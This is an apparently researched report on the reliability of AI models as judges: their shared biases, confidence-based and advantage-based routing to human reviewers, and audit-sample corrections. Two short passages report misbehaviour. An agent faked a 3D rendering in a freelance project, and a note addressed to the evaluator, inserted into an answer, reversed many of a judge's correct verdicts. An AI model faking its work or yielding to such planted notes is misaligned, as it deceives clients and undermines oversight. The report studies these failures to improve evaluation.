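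Good formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be justified. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for every model judge except GPT-4o. The human sample is very small, but the gap is large for most of the models. An organisation can avoid the bias by removing the formatting before the model judges the text, unless the formatting itself needs review.

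Models have shown different biases about answer length. In Soumik's test, Llama 3.3 and both Gemini models preferred longer versions of the same answer, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version. When the longer answer was more complete, all five chose it at least 88% of the time. A panel of models from several of these families would have cancelled out some of the bias.

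That may no longer work. Lukassen and colleagues tested five language models from 2026, and all five marked down the better answer when it contained padding. The penalty could be partly fair, because the better answer in those pairs was better only in clarity and coherence, and padding reduces both.

#### Tone and citations

Emotional tone and invented citations had the most widely shared effects in these tests. When Lukassen and colleagues used versions of the better answer that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The language models of 2026 were about as biased. Attaching an invented citation to the worse answer raised a typical decision model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while attaching one to the better answer lowered it to 41%.

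Casu and colleagues used the same test materials with six other models. Tone and citations again changed more verdicts than any other irrelevant cue. When a verdict changed, it moved away from the emotional answer in 97% of cases and away from the answer with the invented citation in 89%. Earlier research had found that models favoured answers with citations, so the citation bias has reversed.

A second model would be little help here. Lukassen and colleagues found that the typed decision models and the language models of 2026 changed their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups. For tone, the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in the language models' changes. Some rewritten answers got worse verdicts from nearly every judge, and others from almost none.

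It is still uncertain whether this is bias. The rewriting may have made some answers less clear, and an invented citation is a good reason to distrust an answer if the judge can tell it is invented. Lukassen and colleagues note that settling this would require human verdicts on the same items for tone and tests with real citations for authority. Casu and colleagues used human annotators, but on ordinary answers without the added cues. Lukassen and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Guiming Hardy Chen and others in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as models.

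#### Popularity and identity

Stating in the prompt that most people prefer one answer biased none of the 2026 language models but five of the eight typed decision models. Two of those five are built on Qwen3.8-27B. The claim changed 6 of every 100 of Qwen's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 26 and 27 for the two models built on it. Anyone replacing a language model with a cheaper derivative therefore needs to repeat the bias tests. The simplest protection is to keep other people's votes out of the prompt.

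Notes about the author's identity are harder to interpret. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) added statements such as "I am a woman" to the better answer. This turned 10% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 19% of o4-mini's into wrong ones. In a study by Lukassen and colleagues, a control note saying the author was a software engineer changed about as many verdicts as notes about sexuality, race or religion. Much of the effect may therefore come from adding any note.

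Zhou and colleagues count only verdicts that were right before the change and wrong after it. This avoids counting errors the judge was already making as bias, but it also counts changes that would have happened by chance. Across all twelve of their tests, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts went from right to wrong and 291 went from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell only from 84% to 82%. For the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the numbers were 1,087 and 118, and its accuracy fell from 69% to 48%.

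### Whether code meets its requirements

A mechanical check can often settle whether a program meets its specification, but reviewers sometimes have only the text. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. The models could not run the code and had to say whether it met the requirement. In some versions they also had to explain their answer, and in others they had to explain it and supply a corrected program if they rejected the original.

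These are the shares of correct programs that each model rejected in MBPP, the largest of the three collections:

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

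Asking for a fix as well as a verdict made every model reject more correct programs, but most also accepted fewer faulty ones. When GPT-4o had to explain its verdict, the share of faulty programs it accepted fell from 3.7% to zero. Among 100 correct and 100 faulty programs, requiring an explanation would make it wrongly reject about 38 more correct programs and accept about 4 fewer faulty ones. The requirement is therefore worthwhile only if accepting a faulty program does more than ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

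The models gave similar reasons for their mistakes. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. In 48%, the model claimed a flaw in the logic, often without giving an input that would fail. In another 14% it cited a requirement that wasn't in the specification, in 13% it claimed an error at a boundary (such as "less than" in place of "at most"), and in 12% it misread the specification. These four reasons dominated in all five models. This shows a shared tendency to find fault, but not that the models rejected the same programs, which would matter more for a panel.

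These results don't make a strong case for human reviewers, because the experiment had no human comparison and the models are no longer current. Testing is also a cheaper safeguard than human review. Jin and Chen propose running both the original program and the model's suggested fix against tests to see whether the supposed fault is real. Human reviewers are more likely to be needed where the requirement is too vague to write a test for.

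### Questions the judge cannot answer

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so a judge may recognise a good solution to a problem it couldn't solve. The judge fails when it shares the writer's mistake. Zhou and colleagues classify such failures as errors rather than biases, because they come from missing knowledge and not from an irrelevant cue. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy. For dividing review between humans and models, though, a knowledge gap that all the available models share does the same damage as a shared bias.

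Sometimes a better model can handle items that a weaker one judges poorly. Lukassen and colleagues cite a comparison in which Jev, a typed decision model, came within three points of GPT-6 when the verdict could be decided from the text itself, but fell behind on mathematics and code. Mathematics and code items should go to a stronger model before they go to a person.

Other gaps depend on what the judge can inspect. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results for the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents can complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and 3D design. Human evaluators compare all of the agents' work with a paid professional's. The best agent, Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects.

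The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an example of why an AI judge would struggle to assess this work. GPT-5.5 faked a rendering (a finished image of a 3D model), and a reviewer could catch this only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry. An AI judge therefore faces the same limits as the AI worker. In the same project, a second AI agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it, but most results still fell short of professional quality. The success rate alone doesn't show whether the critic missed the faults or the first agent couldn't fix them.

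Humans have the advantage here because they can open the file and use the software. A person who saw only the rendered image could be fooled as easily as a model. The advantage will shrink as models get better at using such tools, and the agents in this project already had access to more than 30 professional programs.

### Moral and political questions

Moral questions often have no agreed correct answer. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) partly avoids this problem by testing whether answers are consistent. If someone says "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to stay silent, at least one answer must be wrong, whichever choice is right.

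The preprint *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* reports an experiment that compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they more often endorsed doing nothing over acting. They were also more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, though few would call that an error.

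A second experiment with 490 people found the omission bias again. Cheung and colleagues also found that the models, except GPT-4o, tended to answer "no", even when rewording the question reversed what "no" meant. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), a PsyPost article, reports that the models included versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Llama, and that people's answers stayed relatively stable when the wording changed. In a third experiment, with everyday dilemmas from Reddit, the models again showed both biases and people did not.

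An organisation can easily guard against the tendency to answer "no" by asking the question both ways and treating contradictory verdicts as undecided, much like swapping the order of two answers. The preference for inaction is harder to catch, because a model that always recommends doing nothing can answer both versions consistently. This preference appears in models from different developers and is weaker in people, so it is one of the better reasons for human review. But the models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

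Other studies make it doubtful that models share moral views more generally. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' responses. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld. Their criticism applies to any study that presents each question in only one way, but it applies less to Cheung and colleagues, who deliberately varied the wording.

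Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models on dilemmas involving legally protected characteristics. Every model was biased, but the preferences depended on the model and the dilemma. Models with public weights favoured marginalised groups more strongly.

None of these experiments tests how models judge political arguments, and results on moral dilemmas are only weak evidence of how they would. Human review also offers less protection against bias on political questions, because the verdict will depend on who gives it. An organisation that replaces a model with a single reviewer may only exchange one political leaning for another. It would need several reviewers with different views, which would make human review more expensive.

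### The evidence by kind of judgement

The table covers only the direction of bias. Where it lists a remedy that takes less work than human review, the bias is a weak reason to use human reviewers, even if every model has it.

| Kind of judgement | Evidence | Shared across models? | Do people do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two answers, by position | Lukassen and colleagues: at most 6 in 100 verdicts change in 2026 language models | Mostly gone, except in typed decision models | No need for people, since asking in both orders removes it |
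| AI-written against human-written work | Zhao and colleagues: human drafts rated 310 by the judge and 1669 by experts | Severe in one model, unclear in others | Yes on overall usefulness; expert examples in the prompt also help |
| A model's own output | Yang and colleagues: 8 of 20 models favour themselves and 9 favour others; Casu and colleagues: 5 of 6 favour themselves | No, each model favours a different author | Not shown; another model can judge instead |
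| Formatting | Soumik: four of five models strongly prefer markdown | Largely | Probably, but only two people took part; removing the formatting is cheaper |
| Length | Soumik: direction varies; Lukassen and colleagues: all five 2026 language models mark down padding | Increasingly | Not tested |
| Emotional tone and invented citations | Lukassen and colleagues; Casu and colleagues: most verdict changes go against the answer with the cue | Yes, often on the same items | Unknown; fake references sway people too |
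| Whether code meets its requirements | Jin and Chen: models reject 35% to 92% of correct programs in the largest collection | Yes in tendency; overlap on individual programs unknown | Not tested; running the code is cheaper |
| Questions the judge cannot answer | The Decoder: a faked rendering that only the 3D file exposes | Where models lack the same knowledge or tools | Yes, if the person can inspect the evidence |
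| Moral dilemmas | Cheung and colleagues: models prefer inaction and tend to answer "no" | Inaction yes, "no" mostly; preferences between social groups differ | Yes on consistency |
| Political arguments | No direct test in these studies | Unknown | Depends on the reviewers |

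## Routing items by confidence or by expected advantage

Every kind of judgement includes easy and hard cases, so knowing that a bias affects one kind doesn't settle who should review each item. A router is the rule or trained model that makes this decision. Some routers escalate an item to a stronger model or a person when the judge model's confidence is low. Others predict whether a person would do better than the model on that item. Confidence is easier to measure because it requires no information about the human reviewers, but a router that relies on it will miss any error the model makes with high confidence.

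### Escalating when the model is unsure

The simplest confidence router accepts a judge's verdict when the probability the judge assigns to it is above some threshold. But these probabilities tend to be too high, and the expected error rate can't be worked out from the threshold alone. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) addresses both problems for judges that choose the better of two answers.

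The confidence score comes from "simulated annotators". The judge model receives five earlier comparisons with one real person's choices and predicts that person's choice on a new pair. It repeats this with examples from four other people, and the five sets of probabilities are averaged, so confidence is high only if the simulated people agree. On one collection of chatbot answers, this cut the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its agreement with people from 22 percentage points to just under 10.

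When the researchers replaced the choices in the examples with random ones, the gap was still only 11 points. Most of the improvement apparently came from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating real people, so an organisation without records of individual annotators loses little.

#### Setting the threshold

The organisation then picks the highest error rate it will tolerate, for example 10%, and collects human labels for a calibration sample. Jung and colleagues used 500 labelled items in their main experiments. They start with the strictest threshold and gradually relax it. At each threshold, they count the accepted verdicts that disagree with the human label and calculate an upper confidence limit for the true error rate. They stop before this limit exceeds the tolerated rate.

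Suppose a threshold accepts 200 of one judge's verdicts. With 14 errors, the observed error rate is 7% and its 90% upper confidence limit is just under 10%, so the threshold passes. With 15 errors, it fails. The margin between the observed rate and the upper limit protects against a calibration sample that happens to contain unusually few errors.

The resulting guarantee is:

P(verdict matches the human label, given confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α

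Here α is the tolerated error rate. The statement holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk that the calibration sample was misleading. In these experiments, δ was 10%.

#### Adding stronger judges

A cascade extends this to several judges. A cheap model, Mistral-7B, evaluates every item first. Items below its confidence threshold go to GPT-3.5, and items below GPT-3.5's threshold go to GPT-4. Each judge needs its own threshold, calibrated only on the items that reach it, because later judges get harder items. Each threshold is allowed a δ/3 chance of being wrong, which keeps the chance that any of the three is wrong below δ. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it stays within the limit if theirs do.

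Jung and colleagues set a target of 85% agreement with people on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The cascade judged 63% of the response pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 alone agreed with people on 78% of all pairs. Accepting its verdict whenever it reported at least 85% confidence met the target in only one split in a thousand.

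Although GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the cascade's verdicts, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as calling GPT-4 once per pair, because simulating five annotators takes five calls to each judge. With one simulated annotator, the cascade cost about a third less than those single GPT-4 calls and still judged 61% of the pairs.

#### What the guarantee assumes

The calibration items must be a random sample from the same stream that the judges will later see. The guarantee also treats the human label as correct, so if the labellers share a model's bias, its biased verdicts count as agreement.

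Jung and colleagues tested one violation of the first assumption by calibrating the cascade on answers from some chatbots and then using it to judge answers from others. The cascade still met its target in about 91% of splits, although at the 85% target it judged only 55% of the pairs. Switching chatbots is a fairly mild change, however, and a new kind of question could hurt performance more.

The guarantee covers only accepted verdicts. In these experiments the cascade abstained on the rest, and nobody measured how well people would have judged them. In a sample with 3 to 5 annotators per item, an average of 90% of annotators chose the majority answer on the items the cascade judged, compared with 82% on the items it abstained on. Competent people therefore disagree on some of the items it abstained on, so human review may add little.

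### A looser guarantee that accepts more verdicts

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a simpler confidence score, based on the average of a judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers. If a judge gives an answer a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%, which counts as very uncertain. Position bias thus shows up as uncertainty, which the threshold can catch. The score requires the judge's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

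SCOPE chooses the most lenient threshold that gives a score of at least 1 on the calibration sample. At a 10% limit, each correct verdict it accepts adds 0.1 to the score and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. For 200 accepted verdicts, this allows 19 errors, five more than Jung and colleagues' rule would allow a single judge.

SCOPE can be more lenient because its guarantee is weaker. Its limit applies to the average over all the calibration samples an organisation might have drawn, so the organisation may still exceed 10% with the sample it did draw. Jung and colleagues limit the chance of that happening.

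With a 10% limit on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, SCOPE accepted 50% to 54% of verdicts by the three larger judges, while Trust or Escalate accepted 17% to 20%. This comparison exaggerates the difference because Badshah and colleagues used a version of simulated annotators that counts five votes instead of averaging probabilities. Its confidence can take only three values, so in practice it could accept only unanimous verdicts.

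On JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, SCOPE accepted 2% of the verdicts by one judge and 11% by another. The error rate stayed within the limit, but an organisation would have to find another reviewer for nearly every item. Both judges were small models from the Qwen2.5 family, and stronger judges should do better.

Calibration does not need many labels, since 200 gave nearly the same coverage as 1,000. Label quality matters more. Flipping 10% of the labels at random cut the share of one judge's RewardBench verdicts that SCOPE accepted from 89% to about 20%. This failure is fairly safe, because random label mistakes look like model errors and tighten the threshold. Labels that err in the same direction as the model would loosen the threshold by making its errors look like correct verdicts.

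#### Trying another model before a person

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends uncertain items through a second mode of evaluation before any go to a person. The judge decided more items this way than it would have by abstaining at once, and the observed error rate stayed at or below the chosen limit in every configuration tested.

Low-confidence items can also go to a stronger model. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) had cheap typed decision models judge every item and escalated the least confident verdicts to Claude Opus 5.5. On LLMBar, which tests whether answers follow instructions, escalating 17% of items gave 91.7% accuracy, the same as using Opus for everything. On JudgeBench, escalating 60% gave 92.3%, below Opus's 94.4%. The cheap models were sometimes wrong while fairly confident, and those items were not escalated.

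### Cascades that end with a person

*Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) adds the human step. Its system answers multiple-choice questions instead of judging other work, but the routing problem is similar. A small Llama model answers first. The system then prompts a model to check whether the answer is correct and uses the probability of "yes" as a raw confidence score. Adjusting this score on 100 labelled examples gives an estimated chance that the answer is correct and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty.

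If the estimate is too uncertain, the question goes to a person. Otherwise the system accepts a confident answer and passes an unconfident one to a larger Llama model, which either answers or passes the question to a person. The thresholds are set to minimise this total:

risk = P(error in an accepted answer) + λc × expected model cost + λa × P(sending the item to a person)

λa is the price of a human answer as a fraction of the cost of an error. The researchers set it to 0.1, close to the $6 / $50 = 0.12 in the earlier cost example. The formula has no term for human mistakes, however, because it treats the expert's answer as the truth. If the expert errs on 10% of items, as in that example, the real price of escalation is 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22. The system should then escalate only when the model's chance of error is above 22%, and a system that uses 12% will send people too many items.

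In a simulation of 1,000 questions per test, the cascade had a lower total risk than either model alone on two sets of school science questions and one set of medical entrance questions. On questions from US medical board exams the benefit was unclear, probably because the confidence estimates were poor. The simulation used the dataset's answer key in place of a human expert. The later conference version, *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making*, adds a general-knowledge test and reports that the cascade did better than single models in most cases.

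The system also adjusts its thresholds as it works, using correct answers from the expert, which it receives only for escalated questions. If the model answers a certain type of question wrongly but with high confidence, those questions never reach the expert, and the system gets no evidence that its threshold is too low.

### Confident errors in one kind of item

The share of errors that a confidence router misses depends on the judge. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines a threshold of 90% confidence, which would accept 3,744 verdicts from Jev, a typed decision model, and escalate 1,106. On RewardBench, Jev made 21% of its errors with at least 90% confidence, compared with 41% for GPT-6 and 53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On JudgeBench, the shares were 12% for Jev, 25% for GPT-6 and 68% for Gemini, so this threshold would escalate less than a third of Gemini's errors there.

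A guarantee on the error rate does not solve this problem, because it applies to the average over all accepted verdicts. In an invented example, a judge compares 1,000 pairs of documents with high confidence. In 900 pairs, both documents have the same kind of author, and the judge errs on 5% of them. The other 100 pair a human-written document with an AI-written one, and the judge errs on half of them because it prefers the AI version. The total is 45 + 50 = 95 errors, or 9.5%, which is within a 10% limit. If the mixed pairs later become 300 of the 1,000, the error rate rises to 18.5%, even though the judge has not changed.

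In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on multiple-choice questions. When the mix of question groups shifted moderately, the error rate under a single threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

To fix this, they calibrate a separate threshold for each group, using a broader group where the narrow one has too few examples. On one of two tests, this eliminated the observed violations for two of the models, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder test, the method either answered no questions or left some excess error in the worst group.

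Separate thresholds also require more labels. With a 10% limit on the error rate and 90% confidence, each group needs at least 22 accepted calibration items, even if the model gets every one right. If ten such guarantees must hold at once, the standard correction divides the 10% risk of a misleading sample among them, which raises the minimum to 44 per group. Real groups need more because the model will make some errors.

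Someone also has to choose the right groups. Salem and colleagues grouped questions partly by difficulty, and when they removed that grouping, violations returned to 11%, the same as with a single threshold. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which adjusts a judge's confidence group by group, warns that its method may not protect groups missing from the calibration data. For example, an organisation that does not separate human-written from AI-written work will not calibrate for the difference.

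### Disagreement within a panel as the signal

Another possible signal is disagreement between models. A person would review an item only if the members of a panel gave different verdicts. Kohli's nine judges, whose errors overlapped heavily, were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and split on the other 681. Their majority vote was wrong on 29 of the unanimous items (9.1%) and 251 of the split ones (36.9%).

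If every split item went to people, they would review 251 of the 280 errors and never see the other 29, but they would have to review 68% of the items. Reviewing the same number of items chosen at random would cover about 191 errors, so disagreement is only a moderately useful signal here.

Kohli's breakdown by size of disagreement makes it possible to compare other rules. The costs below use the figures from the first example ($6 for a human review, $50 for an error and a 10% human error rate) and ignore the small price of the models.

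| Accept the panel's verdict when | Items sent to people | Panel errors sent to people | Panel errors accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,000 | 280 | 0 | $11,000 |
| All nine judges agree | 681 | 251 | 29 | $8,941 |
| At least eight agree | 503 | 213 | 67 | $8,883 |
| At least seven agree | 344 | 157 | 123 | $9,934 |
| At least six agree | 168 | 89 | 191 | $11,398 |
| Always | 0 | 0 | 280 | $14,000 |

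At these prices, accepting verdicts with one dissenter costs slightly less than reviewing them, because the majority is wrong on 21% of them and a human review is worth its fee only when that figure is above 22%. A human error rate of 10% is optimistic for this material, which comes from a collection for studying human disagreement. If the human error rate were 20%, the rule of accepting eight matching verdicts would still be the cheapest, at $11,398. Ordinary work may contain fewer split verdicts, which would make the rule cheaper to apply but not necessarily better at finding errors.

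The number of possible answers also affects how well disagreement between judges identifies items for human review. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but on 22 of those they split between two wrong answers, so a person would have seen them. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether to approve a document, nine wrong judges always agree, so their disagreement can't flag the error.

A router based on disagreement sends items to human reviewers when models differ, but the case for human review is strongest when the models agree on an answer that people would reject.

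### Predicting who will do better

An advantage router compares the model's chance of being right on each item with the person's. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right on one item and the person has a 65% chance. On a second item, the model has an 80% chance and the person has a 97% chance. A confidence router would escalate the first item before the second. If human review costs 12% as much as an error, only the second item is worth sending, because the person's advantage is 17 points on that item and 5 points on the first.

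Researchers call the method of training such a router "learning to defer". Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) introduced the term in *Predict Responsibly*, which trains a model to take the errors of the human decision-maker into account. In its simplest form, the objective is to minimise the average of this quantity over the training items:

(1 − r) × [model is wrong] + r × ([person is wrong] + c)

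The router sets r to 1 to send the item to the person and to 0 to keep it with the model. Each bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 if false, and c is the human fee as a fraction of the cost of an error. Minimising the expression gives the earlier rule, which sends an item to the person when the person's advantage exceeds the fee.

A computer cannot easily minimise this quantity directly, because r jumps between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag solve the problem by treating "hand over" as one more answer the model can choose. Leaving out the fee, the loss for each training item is:

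loss = −log p(correct answer) − [person was right] × log p(hand over)

The probabilities p cover all the ordinary answers plus "hand over" and add up to 1. Suppose that for a certain kind of item, the most likely answer is correct 70% of the time and the person is right 80% of the time. The loss is lowest when that answer and "hand over" have probabilities of about 39% and 44%, a ratio of 70 to 80. Handing over is then the more probable choice, as it should be, because the person is right more often. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising this loss leads to the ideal rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

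#### The data a router needs

Training the router requires the correct answer to each item and the reviewer's verdict on it. For judgement calls, these must come from different people. If the reviewer's own verdict is used as the correct answer, the reviewer is right by definition, and the router will learn to send that reviewer every item where the expected gain in accuracy justifies the fee.

An organisation that uses a commercial model as a judge usually can't retrain it, but it can train a separate router on the model's past verdicts. Only items that exactly one reviewer got right show which of the two did better. If the model errs on 25% of contested items and the person on 10%, independently, exactly one of them is right on 30% of those items. A thousand such items, each with a verdict from both reviewers and a separate reference label, would provide about 300 useful comparisons, and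 fewer if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

Such a router can, in principle, detect a bias even when the judge is confident. Suppose the judge confidently prefers AI-written documents and people don't. The training data will then show that people do better on mixed pairs, which contain one AI-written and one human-written document, and the router can send those pairs to people even when the judge is 99% sure. This works only if the router's inputs help distinguish mixed pairs from others and the reference labels don't share the bias.

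### Choosing a mix of human and model labels

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, apply the idea of expected advantage to training data. Developers train a reward model, which scores answers, on many comparisons in which someone has marked the better of two answers. The question is which comparisons should have human labels and which can have labels from a language model. The researchers' router, HyPER, chooses the mix in several steps:

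1. They collected MultiPref, a set of 10,000 comparisons that each have both a human and a model label. Any mix of the two is therefore available for testing.
2. They trained a performance prediction model. Given a particular mix of human and model labels, it predicts how well a reward model trained on that mix will score on a chosen test.
3. A routing strategy uses these predictions to pick the mix with the highest expected score. Each comparison then gets its label from a person or a model accordingly.

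HyPER scores a label by its effect on the finished reward model, so it does not need to decide which label is correct for each comparison. It can also account for errors in one direction doing more harm than scattered ones, which a flat penalty per error cannot.

Reward models trained on HyPER's mix of human and model labels did 7% to 13% better on RewardBench than models trained on either kind alone. The router also worked with other base models and on preference data it was not trained on. When the reward models were used to pick the best of several candidate answers, training on the mix improved results by 2% to 3%. Using only human labels was therefore not the best choice, even if their price is ignored.

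Prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity benefited the most from human labels. A rule that sent people the most dangerous or difficult prompts first would therefore have used some human labels on prompts that benefited less from them. The moderate prompts may have benefited most because models handle obvious dangers well and people also struggle with very complex prompts, but the result alone doesn't establish this.

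HyPER's main limitation is the score it maximises. If the test that produces the score rewards a bias, the router will favour labels that produce that bias in training. An organisation that grades exams or approves documents has no reward model whose score could measure the quality of its decisions, so it would have to go back to comparing reviewers item by item. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) points out that Miranda and colleagues tested reward models and the selection of answers, but left open whether the gains carry over to training a language model.

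*Who Should We Listen to More?* studies the further complication that people want different things. It assigns a limited number of comparisons to people and the rest to a model, then measures how well the resulting labels represent the preferences of each of several user types. A mix of human and model labels with the best average score may serve one group badly, just as an average error limit can hide a high error rate in one kind of item.

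### When items, models or reviewers change

Both kinds of router depend on measurements of past work, so a change in the items undermines them most directly. When Badshah and colleagues calibrated SCOPE on the relatively easy RewardBench and used it on two harder sets, the error rate among accepted verdicts was 15% to 20%, above the 10% limit. Calibrating on harder items and moving to easier ones kept the error rate to 7% or less, but SCOPE then accepted fewer verdicts than the limit allowed.

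*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar warning about Jev, whose thresholds need recalibrating for each workload. If one right and one wrong verdict are drawn at random, Jev is more confident in the right one 87% of the time on ordinary pairs. This falls to 77% on pairs that use style to mislead the judge. When Jev judges prose without a reference text, it falls to 52%, which is so close to chance that no confidence threshold can separate good verdicts from bad ones. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) also finds that when a judge must choose among many alternatives, higher confidence no longer reliably means closer agreement with people.

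Authors may also change the items on purpose. In Subramanian's tests, the confidence of one version of Jev matched its accuracy more closely than any other judge's did. But inserting a note addressed to the evaluator into the worse answer reversed 23% of that version's correct verdicts. Calibration on ordinary answers does not protect against authors who learn to write such notes.

Changing the judge model requires new calibration even if the items stay the same. A 90% threshold that catches most of Jev's errors would miss most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. An advantage router also goes out of date because a better model may remove the human advantage it learned. In the first cost example, a new model that errs on 20% of contested items instead of 25% would cost $10.01 per item, compared with $11 for a person, but the old router would keep sending those items to people.

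Changing the human reviewers does not affect the guarantees of Jung and colleagues or SCOPE, because these cover only the verdicts that no person reviews. It does affect the total number of errors, and it can make an advantage router choose wrongly. If the person's error rate on contested items rose from 10% to 14%, a human review would cost $13, and the model would become the better choice at $12.51. A new reviewer could cause such a rise, and so could the router itself, because a person who receives only the hardest items may err more often than they did when tested on ordinary ones.

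Routine operation may not reveal any of these changes. Once a router is in use, humans mainly review the items it escalates, so their verdicts do not reveal a rise in confident errors. Detecting such a rise requires humans to review a random sample of all items, including those on which the model was certain.

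## Human audit samples and the correction of model bias

An audit sample is a set of items chosen at random for human review, regardless of the model's output. People review escalated items to correct them, and use the audit sample to measure how often the model is wrong, including where it was confident and where every judge on a panel agreed.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge model that checks AI agents handling transactions in conversation. In one batch, the judge flagged no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. If people had reviewed only the conversations the judge flagged, they would have reviewed none from that batch.

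### The chance of finding an error

If an error affects a share r of all items and people review n items drawn at random, the chance that at least one affected item is in the sample is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A random sample of 150 items has a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of including at least one instance of an error that affects 2% of items. If people find no errors in the sample, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%. Rarer errors need much larger samples, about 600 items for an error rate of 0.5% and 3,000 for 0.1%. A sample of 150 gives almost the same confidence for a million items as for ten thousand.

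One affected item may not be enough to reveal a bias, because a single wrong verdict looks like a random error. A sample of 150 contains three affected items on average, but has only a 58% chance of containing at least three. If reviewers miss a fifth of the affected items, their chance of catching at least one falls from 95% to 91%.

Shared errors are easier to recognise when they tend towards one verdict. In the first test, 51% of the mistakes on items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong were verdicts of "contradiction", although that was the correct answer for only 16.5% of the items in the test. Disagreement within the panel could not flag the 29 unanimous errors, but a random sample of 32 unanimous verdicts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

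### Correcting an average with audited items

An organisation often wants to know an overall rate, such as the share of answers that deserve approval. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that even if an AI judge agrees with people on 90% of answers, its average can be up to 10 percentage points too high or too low.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, uses the audit sample to remove this bias:

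estimate = average judge verdict on the unaudited items + average of (human − judge) on the audited items

In an invented example, a judge reviews 10,000 answers and people audit 300 of them. The judge approves 82% of the 9,700 unaudited answers. In the audit sample, it approves 80% and people approve 72%, a gap of −8 points. The corrected estimate is therefore 82 − 8 = 74%.

The variance of the estimate has two parts:

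variance = Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / n

N is the number of unaudited answers and n is the number of audited ones. Suppose the 8-point gap arises because people reject 30 audited answers that the judge approved and approve 6 that it rejected. The variance is then 0.148 / 9,700 + 0.114 / 300, which gives a standard error of 2.0 points. An estimate from the 300 human labels alone would have a standard error of 2.6 points, and people would have to label about 510 answers to match the corrected estimate. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the second term, so collecting more judge verdicts would barely help.

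A poor judge can make the plain estimate worse than the human labels alone. If the judge and people disagreed on 30% of the answers, equally often in each direction, the gap would have a variance of 0.30, compared with 0.20 for the human labels. A tuned version avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = average human verdict on the audited items + λ × (judge's average on the unaudited items − judge's average on the audited items)

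Setting λ = 1 gives the plain estimate, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge. The best weight in the 300-answer example is about 0.75, which gives 72 + 0.75 × 2 = 73.5%. This estimate is as precise as one from about 560 human labels.

Both versions need a random audit sample. If people label only escalated answers, the measured gap will reflect the judge's hardest cases, and applying it to the other answers will overcorrect them.

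### Correcting with the judge's error rates

An older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, uses two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it identifies, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. The correction is:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

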